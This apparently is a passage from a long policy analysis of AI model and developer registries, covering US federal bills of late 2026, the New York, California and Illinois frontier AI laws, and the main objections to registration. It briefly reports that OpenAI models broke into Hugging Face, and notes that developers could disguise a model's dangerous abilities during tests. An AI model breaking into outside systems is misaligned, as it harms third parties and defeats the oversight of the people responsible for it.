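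The earlier texts don't establish a link either. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework came soon after the Carnegie commentary, but also after Sam Altman had called for licensing, which the senators proposed. Registration is common enough in law that several people could have suggested it independently.

### The rival bills of late 2026

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. A summary isn't enough to show whether the legal duty in the July clause will keep its exact wording, but the clause is good evidence of what the sponsors wanted in the summer.

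On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released the outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but not registration. Beyer said that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could add it.

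The two House bills differ more sharply over what states may do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules. Because a registry is largely a form of compulsory transparency, a state that wanted its own model registry would have much more freedom under the SAFE AI Act.

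Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package", according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere. Licensing, which requires approval before release, goes much further, since a monitor can report a danger without having the power to stop a launch.

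Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was also negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that autumn. The bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. The reported terms don't include a register, although a power to block a release implies that someone tells the government about the model beforehand.

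Two other proposals were circulating by November. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, proposes stricter oversight. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, like the levels used for laboratories that handle pathogens, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. These examiners would see far more than a registry official who read a form twice a year, but the government would need many more examiners than registry officials.

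### Prospects after the elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it still in Energy and Commerce in early September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

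The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, as S. 5616 did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. About four weeks remain, which is very little time for bills that still lack a final text or have only just appeared.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Trahan will then be in the majority on Energy and Commerce, and Schiff will be in the majority in the Senate. Thune will no longer be majority leader or Cruz chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, so any deal they haven't finished will need the support of new leaders. The Democrats' victory probably helps the bills that leave states free to act, since much of the opposition to the June draft came from groups that wanted to protect state laws.

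President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. This is a serious obstacle for the MONITOR Act, since Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing. A duty to file a company's name, owners and telephone numbers would be much easier for the White House to accept. But that duty would be one clause of a larger bill, so the president would also be deciding on the bill's audits, fines and limits on state law.

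A company register like the one in section 4(k) has a fair chance of becoming law if Congress passes any broad frontier AI bill in 2027, because sponsors from both parties have already accepted it and it would cost companies almost nothing. A model registry on the 2024 design is less likely to pass. Lawmakers who want light rules can point to the reports that developers would publish anyway, and those who want strict rules are now asking for the power to block a release. The scholars' design falls between the two, and it would need a sponsor willing to add models to the registration form and extend the law to buyers.

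## Have US states adopted anything like a registry?

New York has come closest to a registry. From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers may not build, sell or run a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement with a state office. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement describes the company and doesn't have to name any of its models. The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents.

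### California's two bills

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would probably have given state officials more information about individual models than any state law passed since. The developer of a covered model would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first putting the model to use, and again every year. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, pay for a yearly audit and be able to shut the model down.

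The attorney general would have ended up with a file on every covered model, although the bill didn't mention a registry. Newsom objected that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A registry with a compute threshold would also miss those models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026. It drops the compliance statements, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. No developer has to register, so an official would have to compile a list of frontier models from the companies' websites.

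### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is law but not yet in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It summarizes the act's duties as governance, transparency, audits and incident reporting, so the act doesn't appear to create a register.

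The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An auditor with access to a company can test its claims, while an official reading a registration form mostly has to trust them. The Illinois approach should therefore work better than a registry for checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but it would be less useful for finding a developer that nobody knew about.

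### What New York requires

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

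Most of the new text follows California. The two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York added a filing duty that California's law doesn't have. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out, requires each large frontier developer to file a "disclosure statement" containing:

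- its name and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its major owners, including anyone who has held 5 percent or more of a private company in the past five years
- three people whom officials can contact

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or if important information in the statement changes.

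The duty applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. If Northmoor, the invented developer of Tern 3, sells its models in New York and had $600 million in revenue in 2026, it would have to file by 1 January.

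Each large developer also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the whole act, including incident reports. The law gives no formula for dividing that cost. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000.

After a hearing, a company can be fined $1,000 a day for not filing or for not correcting false information. A full year of fines would be $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. A company would still owe any fee it skipped, so it couldn't save money by paying the fine instead.

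New York's attorney general has two other powers that could matter more than the daily fine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, when a large developer fails to send the state a document that the act requires. These documents seem to include the disclosure statement. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, under a general statute not specific to AI.

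The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, runs the register through a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it.

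DIGIT is very new. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the compliance lawyer Marc Gilman, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). One person could manage a list of ten companies, but would struggle to also read their risk reports closely.

| Law | Register | What developers publish | What they report to the state | Status in December 2026 |
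|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | No, but a yearly statement on each covered model | Safety plans, with deletions | Compliance and incidents | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Incidents and risks from internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, of large developers | The same as in California | The same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
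| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Reports on new models | Incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Is it a registry in all but name?

New York's law creates a registry of companies. A developer must file before it can lawfully operate, but it doesn't have to pass a test. The state invites companies "to Register" in its announcement, which SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) reproduces. The statute mostly uses the word "disclosure", although its clause on ownership refers to "the time of registration".

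It is not a model registry and would do little for the visibility that Hadfield wants. Northmoor would give its address, owners and contacts in its statement but leave out Tern 3. When Northmoor released Tern 3 in March 2027, it would publish a report with the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't require Northmoor to publish the training compute or describe the training data.

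In New York, Northmoor could delete trade secrets from that report, and officials would normally read the same shortened version as everyone else. Northmoor would only have to keep the full version for five years. The House's FRONTIER Act would make developers send officials a complete copy.

Large developers will have to send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The 2024 registry design has no equivalent because it covers models only once they are publicly released. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) uses July's break-in at Hugging Face to show why internal use matters.

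Officials will learn less from incident reports than one might expect. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If spies copied the weights of Northmoor's Tern 3 but nobody had yet been hurt, Northmoor might not have to report the theft to New York.

DIGIT could try to turn the register from a list of companies into a modest model registry without a new law, by asking for the name, training compute and release date of each frontier model. Under the act, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT may separately consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer might argue in court that the legislature meant the form to cover only the company, but the act's wording gives DIGIT a good case.

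The law also lacks the enforcement the scholars proposed. A bank doesn't have to check that its supplier has registered, and DIGIT has no stated power to suspend a registration because a model is dangerous. According to Spangler, Hochul has suggested the state could look into an AI "kill switch". A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make developers keep the technical ability to slow or shut down a system, while Hadfield's off-switch would work through the register.

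### Hadfield's claim about the United States

In her 2026 essay, Hadfield finds it "striking" that the US has "no registration regimes in place specifically with respect to AI". She writes that developers are affected only by ordinary registration for businesses and for products that happen to contain AI, such as medical devices.

This is still literally true in early December 2026, but it will stop being true on 1 January, when New York's duty begins. Her broader complaint will still hold, because no American government will have a register of frontier models, and the federal government will have no register of any kind.

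The closest federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, may also be based on New York's text. The House bill appeared four months after Hochul signed the final RAISE Act. Its registration clause forbids the same activities in nearly the same words and requires the same ownership details and the same three contacts, though some of the numbers differ. Adopting New York's definition of an affiliate, which covers both direct and indirect control, would fix the gap in the federal definition.

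This makes it much less likely that the sponsors took their clause from the Carnegie commentary or the 2024 report. Hadfield's work could still have influenced New York's drafters, but a financial regulator runs the register, and a list of owners and office addresses looks more like ordinary financial regulation.

### State and national registers

McKernon and colleagues wanted a national register partly because they doubted that a state could enforce its rules against the largest technology companies. New York is a better test of this than most states, because a developer that kept its models out of New York to avoid the law would lose its customers on Wall Street, while registering takes only a short form. Nearly every large American developer will probably register, so the list may come close to a national one.

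A state office is at a greater disadvantage with classified information. Federal agencies test models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and DIGIT has no right to see the results. It also couldn't easily compare a company's filing with intelligence about foreign spies. The act does let DIGIT share incident reports and summaries of internal risks with other government bodies.

New York has technical help from Hochul's new research centre at Binghamton University, which is to bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced models, using a computing project called Empire AI. CAISI, the federal testing team, has fewer people, but they test models full time and can test some major ones before release. The RAISE Act doesn't require companies to give New York's researchers anything.

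States have a harder time enforcing their rules against foreign developers. The act covers any large developer whose frontier models operate in New York, wherever the company is based. But New York can't use export controls or negotiate with another government, and it would struggle to collect $1,000 a day from a company with no American assets. Its most effective option may be to work through the banks and insurers that its Department of Financial Services already supervises, since examiners could ask them whether their AI suppliers are on the list.

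Duplicate filings are a small problem so far. A company can publish one safety framework and one report per model to satisfy both California and New York, though it has to meet two deadlines for reporting incidents. If all 50 states copied New York's form, the paperwork would still be manageable for a company with $500 million in revenue. It would become a burden if each state added its own questions about models or set its own compute threshold.

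As a partial remedy, New York's law lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports if the developer sends it copies. The law has no similar arrangement for the disclosure statement. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The same platform could perhaps hold a single registration form.

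### Could the federal government override these laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI, though Congress has tried to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The House draft of June 2026 includes an override, but it hasn't become law.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. In a September 2026 statement to Spangler, the White House was still criticizing what it called a "patchwork of conflicting state laws."

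The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. According to JD Supra, a challenge would need further agency action or a court case. The government could argue that New York is regulating business across the whole country, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. But the RAISE Act applies only to models that developers build, offer or run at least partly in New York. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban pork sales based on how the pigs were raised, even if they were raised in other states. Requiring developers to file a name and address is a much lighter condition for selling in a state. The requirement that companies write risk reports is more open to legal challenge, because developers could also challenge it as compelled speech.

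Congress is therefore a bigger threat to New York's register than the task force. The Democrats who take over both houses in January are less likely to override state laws without replacing them, but they might accept limits on the states in exchange for strong federal rules. If those rules included the FRONTIER Act's registration clause, the country would lose very little on registration itself, since the federal form requires almost the same facts and the fine for ignoring it is ten times as high. But New York could lose the chance to add models to its form, which is now the easiest way for any American government to start a model registry.

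## What are the main objections to registration itself?

Some objections to a registry would remain even if lawmakers chose a better threshold and protected trade secrets more carefully. Critics doubt that officials could use the filings, that dangerous developers would submit any, or that the filings would reveal much that is new.

### Could officials use the information?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough critical analysis of registration, and it also covers disclosure, licensing and auditing. It examines whether each kind of rule is technically possible, whether an agency could run it, and whether it would damage other goals. One of its eleven authors, Cuéllar, had co-written the 2023 registry proposal, so the criticism doesn't come only from opponents of the idea.

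An agency can't enforce a duty to register unless it can tell which models qualify. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a duty that applied to "dangerous" models would be hard to enforce. A model can also gain abilities after its release, when someone trains it further, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software, so a correct decision to exempt it could be wrong a few months later. Simple tests of ability also go out of date. One 2024 proposal cited by Guha and colleagues would have set the threshold at a score of 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which GPT-4 had already beaten.

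Registering AI by its field of use requires deciding which programs count as AI. This is hard in hospitals, for example, which have long used software to help doctors make decisions.

The agency would then have to check what developers reported, and some claims can be checked only through a detailed audit. Guha and colleagues compare this with the federal database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. Sponsors broke the reporting rules for almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample, although late reporting could cost them thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided punishing anyone. An AI registry may have the same trouble enforcing its rules, since it would have far less experience and staff than either agency.

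A weaker objection is that there would be too many models to register. Guha and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models and worry that even a small share of them could overwhelm a registry. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude nearly all of these, leaving perhaps 30 model families at the start of 2027. The objection applies more to the 2024 design's test for dangerous fields, which could cover hundreds of much smaller models.

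Developers might also redesign their products to avoid registering. After the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones just below the limit. An AI developer could similarly alter a model to hide its dangerous abilities from a test. Guha and colleagues add that the government sometimes wants companies to avoid a rule, since they may do so by giving up the risky activity.

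The shortage of skilled staff is harder to fix. The article cites a Justice Department program on civil rights and AI that listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time employees. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical expertise that AI governance needs, gives mandatory registration as an example of a policy that could backfire if the government designed and ran it badly. The paper relies partly on an earlier version of the article, so it isn't a separate finding.

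Hadfield replies that a government would gain the expertise through a registry. This is somewhat circular, because officials need some skill to learn anything from a filing. But CAISI already employs about 30 people who test models, so a federal registry wouldn't have to start with novices.

Guha and colleagues accept that registration can reduce the government's ignorance about an industry, and they think its benefit is clearest when officials can connect the information to a decision. Lawmakers could apply this standard to each line of the 2024 form. A model's openness would affect how quickly officials needed to test it, and they would use the emergency contact to know whom to call. It is much harder to name a decision that would depend on a deliberately vague description of a model's architecture, so lawmakers could probably drop that heading.

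The feasibility objection therefore doesn't rule out a small registry run by an agency with technical staff, but it is a strong reason not to start with a large one.

### Would dangerous developers register?

One objection is that companies planning to build something illegal won't register, so officials could end up with detailed records mainly on the developers that worry them least. Proponents largely concede this. Hadfield and colleagues expect that "most if not all compliance" will come from people who mean no harm, and McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons not to register, including fear of exposing themselves to further rules.

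Hadfield and colleagues answer that separating developers that register from those that don't is itself useful, because evading an easy rule gives the police a reason to look more closely at a developer. This works only if officials have some other way to learn that the developer exists. For example, if chip sales and cloud records show that 12 companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model, and only 11 have registered, officials can start by calling the twelfth.

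The twelfth company may also have an innocent reason for not registering, such as using its chips to forecast the weather. Failing to register would be a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence of bad intentions.

The objection also assumes that the danger comes mainly from developers with bad motives, which recent events don't support. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which itself reported the break-in. A well-known company that obeys the law can still build a model that behaves in ways its staff didn't expect. A register of cooperative companies would cover many of the most capable models, and therefore much of the risk of accidents.

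A registry would do much less about deliberate misuse. A criminal can use someone else's frontier model instead of training one, and officials would learn nothing about that customer from the developer's registration.

### How much would a registry add?

State transparency laws and federal testing have weakened the case for a registry since 2023. Many developers also release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks.

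Guha and colleagues rightly want regulators to show that a lack of information is actually preventing good regulation, because a registry costs money to run and enforce. Governments can also learn a great deal without a registry. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute published a report in December 2025 that drew on its tests of more than 30 frontier systems. An American registry might have about that many entries at first, and testing a model usually reveals more than reading its developer's description.

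Measured against what officials can already find, the 2024 design would add less than its authors expected:

| Information | Where officials can find it now | What the 2024 registry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are on sale | Developers' websites and the reports that state laws require | A single list, with emergency contacts |
| Sources of training data | Public summaries under California law | Little, because the detailed form covers only amount and type |
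| Training compute | Outside estimates and a few published figures | A figure from every developer, with penalties for lying |
| Test results | System cards and voluntary government testing | Fuller results, including from developers that publish little |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summaries that large developers send to California | Nothing |

The existing rules have serious gaps, though. California requires developers to report four kinds of incident, but as the Institute for Law & AI explains, three of them count only if someone has already suffered physical harm. The report need only include the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

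The confidential summaries on internal models cover only the assessments that a developer has chosen to make, so a company can limit what California learns by assessing its internal models less thoroughly.

After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders still can't tell from public information whether the internal model mainly responsible took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They therefore don't know whether it was a "frontier model" under California's law, which requires incident reports only for frontier models. A registry that recorded training compute would answer this, but the 2024 design would not have covered the model because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

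This objection is therefore strongest against the registry that scholars designed. When a developer publishes a detailed system card for a released model, the registration form would add a compute figure and some convenience. A registry would add considerably more if it covered internal models and developers that refuse voluntary testing.

### Would it protect large companies from competition?

Filling in a registration form costs roughly the same for a company with ten employees as for one with 100,000, so the burden is greater for small developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on work by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could leave a few rich companies with most of the market. It says many of its concerns about licensing also apply to registration, though Guha and colleagues' final article limits this to "onerous" registration requirements.

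Registration may be harder for small companies than for large ones. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, small agencies struggled more than large ones. Companies may behave differently, but small ones would probably have the same problem because they have fewer people to spare for paperwork.

Registration would probably cost frontier developers little compared with training. BIS estimates a total of 5,000 hours of work a year, which at $300 an hour comes to about $100,000 for each of 15 companies. That is about 0.3 percent of the roughly $35 million that the computing for one 10²⁶-FLOP training run costs today, so a start-up that can pay for the computing can also afford to register.

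Filing can be a much larger share of a developer's costs under the test for dangerous fields, which starts at 10²³ FLOP, or about $35,000 of computing. If a university laboratory had to spend 100 hours at $100 an hour to register a biology model of that size, the filing would cost $10,000, more than a quarter of the computing bill. The laboratory might decide not to release the model, or not to train it.

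A registry could leave officials knowing less about large models than before if it discouraged academic research and work on open models. Guha and colleagues note that much of what the public understands about large models comes from academic research and from people who build and study open models. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting small and non-commercial developers file a one-page form, much as securities law gives "smaller reporting companies" lighter duties. They should also state plainly that a researcher who modifies someone else's open-weight model doesn't have to register the result.

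A less obvious risk is that buyers might distrust developers that aren't registered. Northmoor, the invented developer, would appear on the agency's public page because Tern 3 is large enough to qualify, but a rival with a much smaller model would not. A cautious bank might treat the missing entry as a warning and choose Northmoor, even though the rival had obeyed the law. The registry would then give large developers an advantage, despite requiring no paperwork from small ones. Letting small developers apply for an "exempt" entry would mostly solve this, if applying were free and quick.

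Both the FRONTIER Act and New York's law charge registered companies fees, but their revenue thresholds exempt small companies. A model registry without a revenue threshold should base its fees on revenue or charge none.

With these changes, competition would be a minor objection to registering frontier models, but it would remain a serious objection to any plan that also registered small scientific models.

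### Should the law regulate uses instead?

Amazon's cloud business raised an objection to registration on 7 February 2024, before a Canadian parliamentary committee studying Bill C-27, which included a proposed law on AI. Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, said some earlier witnesses had suggested a federal registry of broad generative models. Companies would enter their models, evaluate the risks and give the government a plan for reducing them. Garon took the company's witness, Nicole Foster, to mean that this was too complex.

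Foster said a list of models is "actually not effective," according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 109* (2024). She argued that a list can't show whether a model works properly for a particular purpose, and that the only way to find out is to test the model for that purpose with the customer's own data. Her objection was not about complexity. Amazon already gave customers information about the uses it recommended for each model.

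Foster said that some risk assessments of AI for particular uses cost millions of dollars. That figure isn't an estimate of what a registry would cost. The registry Garon described would also have required more than the American proposals, which don't make developers assess risks or write a plan.

Her answer is right for customers. A bank that wants to use Tern 3 to approve mortgages needs to know whether the model treats applicants fairly, and the number of tokens in its training data won't help. But officials couldn't use customers' tests to find out who is building the most capable models, which is the purpose of the American proposals. Amazon also had a commercial interest in the question, because it sold access to its own and other companies' models, and rules about uses tend to apply to customers rather than the seller.

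Rules about uses need difficult definitions too, as Foster's own evidence shows. She complained that the Canadian bill treated police use of AI as "high impact", which might cover an officer whose software corrected the spelling on a traffic ticket. Her other example was a job interview by video call, where AI might only blur the background. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would not regulate either models or uses at first, argue that rules about uses can be just as onerous as rules about models. A company that fears compliance costs may buy less AI, which also hurts developers.

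Guha and colleagues make a better version of the argument, with biological weapons as the example. In a class exercise at MIT, it took an hour for chatbots to suggest four viruses that could cause a pandemic and name companies unlikely to screen orders for dangerous DNA. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave largely similar pointers. Making such weapons is already illegal, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. The article suggests that the government might prevent more harm by investigating laboratories outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, than by registering chatbots.

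Governments should do this whether or not they have a registry. But the comparison with Wikipedia used a 2023 chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The argument also depends on the attacker needing something physical that officials can control, and a hacker needs only a computer. Hacking is the model ability that has worried officials most this year.

Some harm also happens before anyone uses a model. The Hugging Face break-in involved no customer and no application for a regulator to supervise, so rules about uses would not have covered it. However, this supports early registration, not the 2024 design.

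Critics are right that the agencies that already regulate banks and hospitals would handle most everyday harms, such as an unfair loan decision or a bad medical recommendation, better than a registry would. Registration would do little for those agencies except help them identify the model involved. The case for registration depends on harms that no such agency covers.

### Is a list too weak to matter?

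People who fear a catastrophe object that registration doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues warn more generally that regulators who ignore what is feasible may produce "regulation as window dressing".

A weak rule could even do harm if people mistook it for a strong one. The article makes this point about public disclosure rather than registration. Its example is US Customs and Border Protection, which at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its published list of AI tools. The omission would have misled anyone who trusted the list. A model registry could mislead people in the same way, particularly if developers advertised their entries or Congress used the registry as a reason to postpone stronger laws.

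McKernon and colleagues reply that they never meant the registry to work alone. Bullock (2026), who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, likewise wants governments to build capacity now so they can competently regulate far more advanced systems later. That plan fails if Congress creates a registry and then loses interest.

A little evidence suggests that registration can change behaviour by itself. Guha and colleagues cite research by their co-author Colleen Honigsberg suggesting that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They think AI developers might likewise set up better internal controls. But a hedge fund adviser that registers with the SEC also has to accept inspections, so registration alone may explain little of the drop in misreporting.

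They also suggest a way to strengthen a registry without giving officials a veto. In medicine, researchers register a trial before they run it, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or change the measure of success afterwards. AI developers could do the same with safety tests. Before testing Tern 3, Northmoor would tell the agency which 50 hacking exercises it planned to use and how it would score them. If the model then did alarmingly well, Northmoor couldn't quietly substitute harder exercises to make it look less capable. Developers would have some extra paperwork, but the agency wouldn't set a pass mark.

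Guha and colleagues would rather start with a system for reporting accidents and other harmful events, both compulsory and voluntary, because it would reveal new risks as they appeared and need little technical capacity. If only one of the two systems were possible, incident reporting would probably be the better choice, since it covers harm that has happened or nearly happened. But Guha and colleagues also expect that officials would struggle to match reports to models without registration. A minimal register of names, versions and contacts would be enough for this.

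If the goal is to prevent disasters, the objection that registration is too weak is largely correct. Hadfield's off-switch would make the registry stronger but also more like a licence, so proponents can't fully answer this objection without strengthening the case of critics who call registration too strict. Congress could at least make failure visible by requiring the agency to report each year which decisions the filings had influenced. If the agency could name none after three years, Congress would have good reason to close or replace the registry.
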